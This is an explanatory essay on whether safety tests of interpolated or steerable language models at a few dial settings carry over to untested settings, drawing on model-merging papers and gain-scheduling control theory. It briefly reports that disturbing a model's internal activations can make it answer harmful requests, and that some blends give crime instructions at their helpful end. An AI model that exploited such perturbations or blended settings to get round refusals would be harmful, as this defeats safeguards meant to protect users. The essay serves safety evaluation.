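# Do safety properties hold between the tested settings of interpolated models?

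## Interpolated models, their settings, and what counts as verified

Some AI models come as a continuous family, and a setting λ, usually a number from 0 to 1, determines which model in the family answers. One reason to build such a family is to let customers choose how readily a chatbot refuses requests. They disagree about the right balance between a chatbot that refuses too readily to be useful and one that never refuses, which is dangerous.

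A chatbot might have a dial that runs from "harmless" at λ = 0 to "helpful" at λ = 1. Its developer tests it at 0, 0.5 and 1 and finds the number of dangerous answers acceptable each time. A customer then sets the dial to 0.7, which produces a model nobody has tested. To claim that this or any other untested setting is safe, the developer has to assume that a model between two tested settings behaves much like its neighbours.

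Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, built LambdaMix, a language model with a dial that lets users shift the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining. They show its answers to one test prompt, about manipulation techniques in marketing. An automatic scorer, which gives safer answers higher scores, rated the answer from the harmless end of the dial 10.6 for harmlessness, the one from the helpful end 7.8, and the one from the midpoint 5.8. This is only one prompt with one answer per setting, so it is weak evidence of danger. Averaged over all the test prompts, the model's harmlessness never fell from one tested setting to the next as the dial moved through eleven settings towards harmless. A safety claim can be about this average or about individual answers, which may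 not follow the same pattern.

### Weights, fine-tuning and policies

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, with simple non-linear steps in between. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its weights, or parameters, and a modern language model has billions of them. Pre-training sets the weights by having the network predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) defines fine-tuning, the next stage, as ordinary training that starts from the pre-trained weights. A developer might fine-tune one copy of a model on helpful answers and another on harmless ones, producing two models in which almost every weight differs slightly.

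A policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. For a language model the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The rule is a matter of probabilities: Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, write the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x as a product, one factor per token:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|y₁, x) · … · π(yₙ|y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

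The model draws each token at random from these probabilities, so the same policy can give a safe answer to a prompt on one run and a dangerous answer on another. Safety claims about language models are therefore usually about how often dangerous answers occur.

### How developers make a continuous family

The simplest method is weight interpolation. It needs two parent models of the same design, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. If θ₀ is the full list of weights of the first parent and θ₁ that of the second, the model at setting λ has the weights

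θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁

At λ = 0.7, a weight that is 0.20 in the first parent and 0.60 in the second becomes 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.48. The first parent is at λ = 0 and the second at λ = 1. Blending them requires no training, and the resulting model takes no more compute to run than either parent. This differs from averaging the two models' answers, which requires running both. Because a network is not linear, the model with the average weights does not generally give the average answer. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey of the field, warns that adding up weights can produce behaviour that simple linear models do not predict.

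A model soup extends the recipe to several parents fine-tuned from the same start. Wortsman's group mostly took plain averages, (θ₁ + … + θₖ)/k, but the proportions can be any numbers that add up to 1, so the setting is a list of numbers instead of one. With three parents, the setting is a point in a triangle, which leaves much more room between tested settings than a line does.

Many soups are used only at the setting that was tested, so the question of untested settings doesn't arise. The final pre-trained checkpoint in the *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) is a weight average of four specialist models, and its developers can test that fixed average like any other model. *BYOL* (2026), a project to add low-resource languages to existing models, swept λ to find the best blend for Chichewa, chose 0.6, and reported bias and toxicity scores for the blended model. Untested settings become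 a concern when the developer leaves λ adjustable.

Task vectors are another way to write down a blend. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtract the weights of a pre-trained model from those of its fine-tuned version and call the difference τ the task vector. Adding it back in a chosen amount gives

θ_new = θ + λτ

If θ is the pre-trained model that τ came from, λ = 1 returns the fine-tuned model, and values between 0 and 1 give exactly the weight interpolation above, since θ₀ + λ(θ₁ − θ₀) rearranges the same sum. λ can also fall outside this range, and a negative value moves the model away from what fine-tuning taught it. Ilharco and his co-authors fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which cut toxic output from 4.8% to 0.8% of generations. They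 chose λ on held-out data.

Several vectors can act at once, each with its own multiplier. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) give the user one multiplier for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, which the user can change in seconds. Adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model, can be combined in the same way. LambdaMix adds one adapter for each objective, scaled by that objective's share of the setting. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of agents trained in stages, describes merged performance as "highly non-uniform" in λ, because each capability responds differently to the size of its task vector. This observation is about capability, not safety, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

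It is also possible to leave the weights alone and mix what comes out. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, and a function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Liu's group run an aligned model, meaning one trained to follow human preferences, beside the reference model it came from, and sample each token from

softmax[λ · h_aligned + (1 − λ) · h_reference]

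where h stands for the logits. Averaging logits amounts to taking a weighted geometric mean of the two sets of probabilities. The method has some theory behind it. Alignment training usually includes a penalty for straying from the reference model, and Liu and his co-authors prove that, for the ideal solution of that training problem, mixing the probabilities of whole responses in this way gives exactly what a different penalty strength would have given. Mixing token by token is an approximation to that. It also doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, mix logits too, but get the second set from an added layer within one model.

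In Liu's demonstration, the mixture answers a question about how to make a fake credit card. It gives instructions at λ = 0 and strongly advises against making one at λ = 1. At λ = 1/6, it declines to condone crime, then gives a general overview of how to do it. At λ = 10, far beyond the aligned parent, the warning starts to become incoherent.

Finally, a developer can train one model to take the setting as an input, which is called a conditioned policy. The preference may be part of the prompt, or it may act on the model's internal weights; *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes examples of both. LambdaMix is a conditioned policy as well as an adapter method, because its training covers many settings and rewards the model at each one for matching the preference that setting represents. The intermediate settings of a conditioned policy have therefore had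 some direct training, unlike those of a weight interpolation, but training at a setting does not test it.

### A safety property, and three claims about it

The word "safe" is too vague to test, so a safety property here means a stated limit on behaviour. For a family of models, the natural form is a limit on the failure rate r(λ), the share of test cases on which the model at setting λ does something it should not. For example, the limit might be r(λ) ≤ 1% on a given set of prompts, with a given judge deciding what counts as a failure. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of a neighbouring field, concludes that the most defensible safety claims name the domain, threat, time horizon and version under which the test took place. Claims about interpolated models should also name the setting.

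A claim that a blended model is safe also needs to name the property, because a blend can keep one safety property and lose another. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, blended a small model trained to grade how harmful a medical prompt is with one trained to refuse harmful prompts. A plain average of the two (λ = 0.5) refused 81.1% of adversarial prompts, close to the refusing parent's 88.0%, but its accuracy at grading harm was 12.7%, compared with 77.0% for the grading parent.

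With a property r(λ) ≤ ε fixed, where ε is the permitted failure rate, there are three claims a developer might make:

- *At the tested settings:* r(λ) ≤ ε at λ₁, λ₂, …, λₙ.
- *On average over the range:* ∫₀¹ r(λ) dλ ≤ ε.
- *At every setting:* r(λ) ≤ ε for all λ from 0 to 1.

The claim about every setting implies the other two, but neither of them implies it. Suppose the failure limit is 1%, and the chatbot described at the beginning fails on 0.2% of prompts everywhere except between λ = 0.675 and λ = 0.725, where it fails on 10%. It passes at 0, 0.5 and 1. It also passes on average, since 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.69%, even though it fails on 10% of test prompts for the customer at 0.7.

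The average also gives every setting equal weight, but people may use some settings more than others. If half of all use is at 0.7 and the rest is outside the bad stretch, users see a failure rate of 5.1%. A developer who knows how often customers use each setting can weight the average accordingly, and the result may be the right number for estimating total harm. It still doesn't help someone who needs assurance about one particular setting.

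Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended pre-trained base models with their instruction-tuned versions and ran safety tests on two such pairs in steps of 0.1. They conclude that any such blend is inherently at least as safe as the base model, a claim that covers every setting, including those they did not test. Their results do not quite support it even at the settings they tested. On ToxiGen, a toxicity test on which they count higher scores as safer, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scores 60.3, and all nine blends score between 57.8 and 59.3. The differences are small and may be noise. They argue partly that a blend adds no new risk to the world because the base model is already public, but the base model's availability does not show how the blend behaves.

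### Measured or proved

Developers nearly always support such claims by measurement. They draw a sample of prompts, collect the answers, have a person or another model judge them, and report the share that fail. That share estimates r at one setting, for prompts like those in the sample. *Provably safe systems* (2023) states that evaluations can prove the presence of problems but not their absence.

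A proof starts from an exact description of the system and the property, and shows that no case within its scope violates the property. A proof that covers every member of a set, including those nobody tested, is a certificate. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (2026) uses logical form to explain how proof differs from testing. In logic, a Π₁ statement is a claim that something holds in every one of an endless series of cases, each of which a computer can check. One counterexample refutes such a statement. A proof can establish it, but passing tests cannot, however many there are, and some true statements of this form have no proof.

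A proof is only as reliable as its premises. The program that checks it has to be sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs, and the mathematical definition of safety has to match what people mean by the word. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) includes these requirements in its definition of a guaranteed safe system, which must have a model of the world, a safety specification, a verifier and a quantitative guarantee that connects the three.

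A proof, like a test, can apply to only one setting. For example, someone might prove that the model at λ = 0.5 never produces a certain output for any prompt in some large class. That would be a strong result about prompts, but it would not show that the same holds at λ = 0.7.

In work on blended models, "verified" often means measured at a finite number of settings, not proved for all of them. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) blend parent models that were each trained on a different reward. They hypothesize that, for every possible blend, each reward is at least the weighted average of the parents' rewards. They "verify" this by scoring a finite number of blends and checking that the resulting curve lies above the straight line between the parents. They also prove that the hypothesis approximately holds in a simplified case, where the rewards are quadratic functions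 of the weights with curvatures that line up. They argue that this case is a reasonable picture when the parents' weights stay close together, but the proof does not guarantee that the hypothesis holds for the language models in their experiments.

### When the setting moves

The customer who keeps the dial at 0.7 risks using a model that fails more often than expected from the tests at 0.5 and 1. Testing more settings, or having a certificate that covers the range, would address this risk.

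A model can also fail because its setting changes during use. The failure rate r(λ) describes answers produced at a fixed setting. If a conversation begins at λ = 0.9 and the user or an automatic rule then changes λ to 0.2, the model must continue from text it would rarely have written at 0.2. It may refuse to continue, or it may follow the pattern of the earlier text, and tests at fixed settings don't show which. With mixed logits, the setting can change between tokens, so several settings can contribute to a single sentence. Even a certificate that r(λ) ≤ ε at every setting doesn't cover this case if it assumes that λ stays fixed throughout each conversation. A similar problem occurs in gain scheduling, where control engineers interpolate between controllers designed for, say, several flight speeds. An aircraft can be stable at each constant speed but unstable while its speed changes. To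 test for this kind of failure, a developer has to try sequences of settings, which far outnumber the settings themselves.

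## Which settings the published methods test

Researchers who build adjustable models usually test them at a list of fixed settings, running the same prompts at each one and plotting the average scores as a curve. They use the curve to show that one model can serve users who want different things, and that their method does this better than rival methods. Developers can reuse these results in a safety claim, but the researchers were answering a different question, which affected both the settings they chose and what they measured.

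### Model soups and rewarded soups

To get the most accurate image classifier they could, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 72 copies of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, varying choices such as the learning rate. They then averaged weights instead of keeping only the best copy. Their main method, the greedy soup, tries adding each copy to the average, starting with the most accurate on held-out images, and keeps it only if the average's held-out accuracy doesn't fall. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the greedy soup scored 81.03% and the best single copy scored 80.38%. A plain average of all 72 scored only 79.97% but beat both on five test sets of less typical images, so the best blend depended on the test even though every test measured accuracy.

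The greedy soup is built so that it can't score below the best single copy on the held-out images used to select the blend. This guarantee covers only that blend's accuracy on those images, and it doesn't extend to blends of the same copies in other proportions.

Rewarded soups made the blend adjustable for each user, with the proportions set only after training. Each parent is trained on its own reward, an automatic score for a quality people want, such as the completeness of a summary. To choose the proportions for a particular user, Rame and colleagues sample a number of blends, score each on validation examples with that user's own reward, and keep the best one.

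With two rewards, "Rewarded Soups" varies the interpolation weight λ from 0 to 1 and plots the resulting curve. It does this for versions of LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, on summarization, technical questions, film reviews and general assistance. In the assistant experiment with four rewards, the possible settings fill a tetrahedron, and the paper reports one of them, the equal blend. It takes that result as confirmation that the method can trade off more rewards. All four rewards score whether an answer is adequate, so the experiment didn't measure harm.

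Rame's group also explain why they don't train a separate model for each preference. They argue that small changes in preference may change the best model a lot, so a developer would need to train a great many models at closely spaced preferences. If they are right, widely spaced preferences are a poor basis for testing as well.

### Training the settings in between

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) object in *Panacea* that rewarded soups never trains on intermediate preferences, which makes it hard to ensure that a blend behaves as the user requested. Conditioned policies do train on them, and differ from one another mainly in where the user's preference weights enter the model.

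He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, put the numbers at the front of the prompt. Their method, MOC, trains on eleven preset preferences: (0, 1), (0.1, 0.9) and so on up to (1, 0). Reward models score the answers, and training pushes the scores up while penalizing the model if its average scores stray too far from the requested proportions. If p is the preference and R̄(p) the list of average rewards the model earns under it, the target is

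MSE(R̄(p), p) ≤ φ for every p on the training list

where MSE is the mean squared error and φ a tolerance. This has the same form as a safety limit at a list of settings. What it limits, though, is the gap between what users ask for and what they get on average, so a user who asks for little harmlessness is supposed to get little. Training also replaces the hard limit with a penalty, which means that the finished model can still exceed φ.

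Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, also use the prompt but avoid reinforcement learning, which cuts computing time to about a tenth. They write reward scores into the prompts and fine-tune the model on responses that earned those scores. When the model is used, a formula converts the user's preference weights into target scores. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *ParetoHqD* that any objective with more than an equal share of the weight gets the highest score in the training data as its target. With two objectives, harmlessness weights of 0.6 and 0.9 therefore give the same harmlessness target and differ only in the helpfulness target, so equal changes in weight do not always change the targets equally.

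Panacea puts the preference into the weights. For each weight matrix it adds an adapter to the frozen original W₀:

W(λ) = W₀ + Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ + Σⱼ sλⱼu′ⱼv′ⱼᵀ

Each product of a column u and a row vᵀ is one direction in which the matrix can change, and its coefficient determines how far it changes. Training sets eight of these coefficients, the σᵢ, which are the same for all users. The others are the user's preference weights λⱼ, multiplied by a learned scale s. Each training step uses a preference drawn at random from the whole range. After training, the model's weights move in a straight line as the user shifts the preference, as in weight interpolation.

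Zhong's group prove a result that covers almost every preference. Under idealized assumptions, including that the model is flexible enough to do as well as possible at every setting, their training recovers the whole Pareto front, the set of trade-offs in which no score can rise without another falling. But a trade-off on the front need not be safe. When asked about ways to steal a car, their model declines at the harmless end of the range and gives instructions at the helpful end, and both answers could lie on the front.

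*Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) offers a general framework for such training and tests it on two summarization datasets. One version puts the reward weights in the prompt. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* describes another, which feeds the weights into the attention layers, where the network combines information from different tokens. LambdaMix, the adapter method from the previous section, starts training at equal weights and gradually widens the range towards both ends.

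Gu and colleagues' ParetoHqD fine-tunes a separate model for each of eleven preferences instead of offering a continuous range of settings. Each model is trained on 100 high-scoring examples that match its preference, then on 50 more that the first round of models helped to generate. A product that offers only these eleven models has no untested settings, but it has to store all eleven, and the paper lists storage as a limitation.

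### Why eleven settings

The table shows how many settings each evaluation covered. For Conditional Language Policy and Rewards-in-Context, the counts come from researchers who later tested these methods as baselines.

| Method | Who ran the test | Settings tested | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model soups | Wortsman and colleagues | A few finished blends | Accuracy on ImageNet and five related test sets |
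| Rewarded soups | Rame and colleagues | A curve from λ = 0 to 1 for two rewards; the equal blend for four | Average reward |
| Conditional Language Policy, prompt version | Karouzos and Aletras | 11 | Average scores, including harmlessness |
| Rewards-in-Context | He and colleagues | 11 | Average humour, helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Panacea | Zhong and colleagues | 11 for two objectives; 21 to 126 for three to five; 715 for ten | Average reward, accuracy at ranking answers, or training loss |
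| MOC | He and colleagues | 11, plus four random sets absent from training | Average humour, helpfulness and harmlessness |
| LambdaMix | Karouzos and Aletras | 11 | Average scores, including harmlessness |
| ParetoHqD | Gu and colleagues | 11 separate models | Average reward; share of garbled answers |

Most of these evaluations measure harmlessness as an average score. None sets a minimum level of safety that the model must reach at every setting, or even at every tested one.

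Karouzos and Aletras tested eleven settings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, a step size they adopted from Zhong and colleagues. It seems to be a convention for drawing curves rather than an estimate of how quickly harmful behaviour can appear as the setting changes. Equal steps in the setting can also produce very unequal changes in behaviour. When Zhong and colleagues tried rewarded soups with three objectives (helpful, harmless and concise), most of the blends clustered in one corner of the score chart. A large part of the range made little difference, so the remaining changes had to happen between relatively few of the tested settings.

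The number of settings grows quickly with the number of objectives. With m objectives and steps of 1/n, a full grid contains

(n + m − 1)! / (n! (m − 1)!)

settings. Ten objectives in steps of 0.1 would make 92,378. Zhong's group used steps of 0.25 for their ten-objective model, which gives 715. Since each non-zero weight in that grid is at least a quarter, no tested setting uses more than four of the ten objectives at once. A user who wants some of everything is a long way from any setting they tried.

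Gu and colleagues still tested eleven settings even with three objectives (harmless, helpful and humorous). They tested the three corners of the triangle of possible weights and eight points inside it. They tested no points on the edges, where exactly one objective has zero weight. For the continuous methods in their comparison, they therefore didn't test what happens when a user switches harmlessness off and divides the weight between helpfulness and humour.

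These studies often summarize a whole curve by its hypervolume, the area of the score chart made up of every pair of scores that at least one tested setting matches or beats on both measures. Bad settings don't lower the hypervolume, because a setting has no effect on the total if another setting on the same dial is better on both scores. When Karouzos and Aletras tested the prompt version of Conditional Language Policy on Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open model, only five of the eleven settings contributed, though a customer could still choose any of the other six.

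One of the tasks tested is to rewrite online comments to keep their wording but give fewer clues about the writer's age, job and so on. On the larger of two models, the version of LambdaMix with the highest hypervolume had three places where moving the dial towards privacy made the privacy score worse. A variant that rescaled the rewards during training removed these reversals but had a lower hypervolume. The rescaled variant may be the better choice for a user who turns the dial up to be safer.

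### Settings absent from training

He et al. tested whether MOC, a conditioned policy, still works at settings it never saw in training. They drew four random sets of new preferences and found no obvious loss of quality, and the average rewards still followed the order of the preferences. This is fairly direct evidence that average rewards follow the preferences between the training settings, at least for this model and these rewards.

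Karouzos and Aletras got less orderly results when they built their own versions of MOC and three other conditioned methods on Qwen3.5-9B. The most orderly of the four, which put the preference in the prompt, had two reversals in harmlessness and three in helpfulness over the eleven settings. These reversals may be noise, because that model's harmlessness varied by only 0.379 points between its best and worst settings, compared with 1.982 for LambdaMix. Still, the perfect ordering that He's group report for MOC may depend on the base model and the training setup.

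*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) studies how models handle ambiguous questions, but its test is closer in form to a safety measurement. The setting is a pair of penalties, one for asking the user to clarify and one for giving several answers, and the researchers count how often the model does each. At penalties absent from training, the frequencies changed smoothly and lay between those at the neighbouring training values. This evidence is more relevant than an average reward because a failure rate is also a frequency. But asking for clarification is a common action that the training deliberately tied to the penalties, and a rare failure that nobody trained for might not change as smoothly.

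The same researchers also gave Gemini models the costs in a prompt, without any special training, and the models did not always act on them correctly. As the cost of asking for clarification rose from 0 to 2 to 20, Gemini-2.5-Flash should have asked less often, but it asked more often, in 24%, 34% and 50% of cases. Gemini-3-Flash did ask less often, with its rate falling from 34% to 22%.

### What an average reward can hide

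Suppose that a model's normal answers score g for harmlessness and its dangerous answers score b. If a share r of its answers are dangerous, the average is

(1 − r)g + rb = g − r(g − b)

If dangerous answers score ten points lower than normal ones, a rise in their rate from 0% to 1% lowers the average score by 0.1 points. On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix's average harmlessness rises by 1.982 points over the ten steps from the helpful end to the harmless end, or about 0.2 per step. A new 1% rate of dangerous answers at one setting would therefore offset about half of a typical step, and the curve would still rise and look smooth. A rate of one in a thousand would lower the average by 0.01 points, which is too little to see on any of these charts.

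An average score limits the possible failure rate only weakly. Suppose no answer can score above 12, and a score of 0 or less counts as a failure. LambdaMix averages 8.487 at its midpoint setting. The highest failure rate consistent with that average is (12 − 8.487)/12, or 29%, which would occur if every failure scored exactly 0 and every other answer scored 12. The true rate is probably far lower, but the researchers would have to count the failures at each setting to find out.

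Gu and colleagues counted one kind of failure, which they call language collapse. They flag an answer if it has fewer than five words or repeats a short phrase more than three times. Averaged over eleven settings, this rule flagged 31% of the answers from rewarded soups and 42% of those from Rewards-in-Context, compared with 7% for ParetoHqD. The rule is crude, and it also flagged 19% of answers from the base model, so some of the flagged answers may have been acceptable. Still, readers would not have guessed this result from the reward curves alone, because Rewards-in-Context had the second-best hypervolume of the six methods compared but the second-worst collapse rate. Because the collapse rates are averages, they don't show whether the failures were spread evenly across the settings or concentrated at a few.

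Other measures are even further from a failure rate. In some of their experiments, Zhong and colleagues take pairs of answers that people have already ranked and check whether training raised the probability of the better answer more than that of the worse one. A model can pass this check on every pair and still produce a dangerous answer when it writes its own.

### Choosing a setting by capability

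A developer who wants one fixed blend has to choose a value of λ, and may use a capability test to do so. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* that slightly disturbing the numbers passed between a model's layers can make it answer requests it would normally refuse. As a defence, they trained models to give their original answers despite such disturbances. To protect the models' general abilities, they then interpolated between each original model (λ = 0) and its trained version (λ = 1). They searched λ from 0 to 0.5 and took the largest value that kept accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, within 0.05 of the original model's. For six models, this rule gave values between 0.1 and 0.5.

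λ is the share of the weight change from safety training that the final model keeps. With λ = 0.5, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, fell from 63% to 16%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate fell only from 37% to 33% with λ = 0.1. The two models differ in many ways, so λ may not fully explain the gap. But the Llama model kept only a tenth of the weight change, and results on a test of common sense ruled out a larger share.

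This case also suggests that a blend can change abruptly. At λ = 0.1, the Llama model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 0.78, the same as the original's. Since the rule selects the largest acceptable value, every higher setting in the search must have lost more than 0.05. If the search used steps of 0.1, as the chosen values suggest, the model went from no visible loss at λ = 0.1 to a loss of more than 0.05 at λ = 0.2.

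The researchers did measure safety at the settings they chose. Someone who borrows the rule would have to repeat those tests.

A developer could also let safety tests decide which settings to offer. In their ethics statement, Karouzos and Aletras similarly recommend that developers test the available preference settings for harmful outputs before deployment and restrict them where necessary. LambdaMix accepts any weight from 0 to 1, so offering only tested settings would mean replacing that continuous range with a list.

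## Control theory: controllers stable at every design point and unstable between them

A developer who has tested eleven settings of a chatbot can offer only those eleven, but an aircraft designer can't restrict an aircraft to the tested speeds, because it passes through every speed in between as it accelerates. Engineers have therefore long built controllers that vary continuously. Control theory describes two ways these can fail even though they work at every tested setting. A blend of two stable controllers can be unstable even when the setting is fixed, and a controller that is stable at every fixed setting can become unstable when the setting changes.

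### Feedback and stability

A controller measures a system and acts to bring it closer to a target. A car's cruise control, for example, opens the throttle when the car slows on a hill. This changes the speed, the controller measures the new speed, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this cycle a feedback loop and the system being controlled the plant.

The controller's gain is how strongly it reacts to a given error. Errors take a long time to disappear if the gain is too low, but if it is too high, the controller overshoots the target, overcorrects in the other direction, and may make the error larger each time. A loop is stable if small disturbances die out and unstable if they grow.

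Near a steady condition, linear equations usually describe the plant well enough. Let x be the list of deviations from the target, x′ their rate of change and u the controller's action. The plant is then x′ = Ax + Bu, where A and B are matrices, or tables of numbers. A controller that applies u = −Kx, with K the matrix of gains, gives

x′ = (A − BK)x

The loop is stable if every eigenvalue of the closed-loop matrix A − BK has a negative real part. An eigenvalue of −2 corresponds to a pattern of deviations that shrinks like e^(−2t), and an eigenvalue of +2 to one that grows like e^(2t). Complex eigenvalues correspond to oscillations, and their real parts give the rate at which the oscillations grow or shrink.

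### One aircraft, many operating points

An aircraft raises or lowers its nose by tilting its elevator, a hinged surface at the tail. The force this produces is roughly proportional to dynamic pressure, which is half the air density times the square of the speed. At the same height, doubling the speed makes the force from a given tilt about four times as large, while climbing into thinner air reduces it. A gain that suits slow flight can therefore be far too high for fast flight.

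Gain scheduling adjusts the controller as these conditions change. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Gain Scheduling*, a set of lecture slides, mark four operating points for an aircraft on a chart of height against Mach number, which is speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. The method usually has five steps:

1. Choose a scheduling variable, such as dynamic pressure, that tracks how the plant changes.
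2. Pick several operating points and approximate the plant at each one with linear equations.
3. Design a controller for each of these linear plants.
4. During operation, measure the scheduling variable and interpolate between the controllers.
5. Check the result, usually by simulation.

The scheduling variable corresponds to the setting λ. One difference from a blended chatbot is that an aircraft's own dynamics change along with its controller.

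Gain scheduling lets engineers apply well-understood linear tools to nonlinear plants. Leith and Leithead, in *Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design*, note that safety certification often relies on linear methods too, so a different approach might need new certification procedures. *Research on gain scheduling* (Rugh and Shamma, 2000) describes early uses in flight control and car engines. Shamma and Athans (1991), in *Guaranteed Properties of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-varying Plants*, report that gain scheduling works in many jet engines, submarines and aircraft, but warn that, without further analysis, good controllers at the operating points don't guarantee even basic stability for the whole system. Engineers rely on extensive simulation instead.

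There is especially little theory on the interpolation step. Leith and Leithead found few results on linear interpolation, although engineers commonly use it. In practice, engineers add operating points until the controllers in between also perform satisfactorily, rather than assuming that they will.

### Two stable controllers and an unstable blend

A plant with only two quantities, x₁ and x₂, is enough to show how a blend can fail at a fixed setting. Suppose that the controller directly sets their rates of change, so that x′ = u, and that it applies u = −K(λ)x. The closed-loop matrix is then −K(λ). Take two controllers with these closed-loop matrices, written row by row:

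λ = 0: [[−1, 4], [0, −1]]

λ = 1: [[−1, 0], [4, −1]]

Both matrices have −1 as their only eigenvalue, so both loops are stable. Interpolating the gains gives

[[−1, 4(1 − λ)], [4λ, −1]], with eigenvalues −1 ± 4√(λ(1 − λ))

The larger eigenvalue is positive whenever λ(1 − λ) exceeds 1/16, so every blend between about λ = 0.067 and λ = 0.933 is unstable. At the midpoint this eigenvalue is +1, and a disturbance that pushes both quantities equally grows about 150-fold in five units of time.

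The instability comes from how the two quantities affect each other. At λ = 0, a deviation in x₂ pushes x₁ away from its target, but x₁ has no effect on x₂. The deviation in x₂ fades by itself, and x₁ then recovers. If x₂ starts at 1 and x₁ at 0, x₁ climbs to 1.47 before falling back. At λ = 1, the roles are reversed. A blend contains both effects at reduced strength, so x₁ pushes x₂, which pushes x₁ again. Neither parent has this feedback loop, and measuring how quickly each parent recovers wouldn't reveal it.

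The change also begins abruptly. Adding 1% of the second controller (λ = 0.01) moves the larger eigenvalue from −1 to −0.60, which slows the eventual recovery by about 40%.

A test at the midpoint would expose this failure, but a weaker cross-effect narrows the unstable range. If 2.1 replaces the 4 in both matrices, only the blends between about 0.35 and 0.65 are unstable, so tests at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 would all find a stable loop. An engineer who recorded how quickly disturbances fade, and not just whether each tested loop was stable, would still have a warning, because the larger eigenvalue at λ = 1/3 is −0.01, close to the stability limit of 0.

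Similar failures have been published for more realistic controllers. Stoustrup and Komareji (2009), in *A Parameterization of Observer-Based Controllers*, took a plant with three state variables that is unstable by itself and designed two controllers that each stabilize it. Both controllers include an observer, which estimates the quantities that the sensors don't measure. Linear interpolation between the two made the loop unstable at some intermediate settings. Calculation from the published matrices shows that the midpoint is one of them, with oscillations that grow by about 4% per unit of time. Both original controllers were already close to instability, since their slowest-decaying oscillations shrink by only about 3% per unit of time with one and less than 1% with the other. These small margins would have been a warning, but the two-variable example fails even though both of its endpoints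 recover quickly.

Chang and Rasmussen (2008), in *Stable Controller Interpolation for LPV Systems*, give an example in which the controllers run side by side and only their outputs are blended, much as mixed logits combine the scores of two language models. Written as equations for the plant's output y and the controllers' internal states z₁ and z₂, it is

y′ = −y + λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂

z₁′ = −0.5z₁ − y

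z₂′ = 0.5z₂ − y

Either controller alone stabilizes the plant, but the blend is unstable for 0.25 ≤ λ < 1. The term 0.5z₂ makes the second controller's internal state grow on its own. When that controller has full influence, the plant's response to it stops this growth, but the response weakens as λ rises until it no longer can. An engineer can switch the second controller off at λ = 1, leaving a stable loop, but at λ = 0.99 it is still running and the loop is unstable. A test result at the endpoint would therefore be a poor guide even to settings right next to it.

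In *LPV Controller Interpolation for Improved Gain-Scheduling Control Performance*, Wu and Kim (2002) warn that three common shortcuts, including linear interpolation of the controllers' matrices, are intuitively appealing but could produce destabilizing controllers.

Better interpolation can prevent this failure. *Interpolation of observer state feedback controllers for gain scheduling* (Stilwell and Rugh, 1999) presents a method that keeps the loop stable at the intermediate settings and uses it to design a missile autopilot. Stoustrup and Komareji's method also stabilizes every blend in their example. Both methods replace the straight line between the controllers with a path chosen to preserve stability. According to Wu and Kim, however, Stilwell and Rugh's guarantee doesn't extend to settings that change quickly.

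### Stable at every instant, unstable over time

A standard textbook example, which Markus and Yamabe introduced, shows why fast changes need separate treatment. The system is x′ = A(t)x, with

A(t) = [[−1 + 1.5cos²t, 1 − 1.5 sin t cos t], [−1 − 1.5 sin t cos t, −1 + 1.5 sin²t]]

Here the setting is the time t. If someone froze the matrix at any moment, its eigenvalues would be −0.25 ± 0.66i, and every disturbance would eventually spiral in to zero. But when the matrix keeps changing, one solution is

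x(t) = e^(t/2)(−cos t, sin t)

which grows without limit. Over 2π units of time it becomes about 23 times as large, whereas the frozen eigenvalues would suggest shrinkage to about a fifth.

Josić and Rosenbaum explain the example geometrically in *Unstable Solutions of Non-Autonomous Linear Differential Equations*. With the matrix frozen, a disturbance follows a lopsided spiral that moves inwards overall but outwards for part of each turn. As A(t) changes, this spiral pattern rotates at a constant speed. The growing solution rotates with the pattern, so it always stays in a part where the motion is outwards.

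Josić and Rosenbaum's theorem implies that this system is unstable when the pattern rotates, in the direction used here, at between about 0.29 and 1.71 radians per unit of time. Disturbances die out at speeds below and above that range, so an engineer who tested only a very slow rotation and a very fast one would miss the instability.

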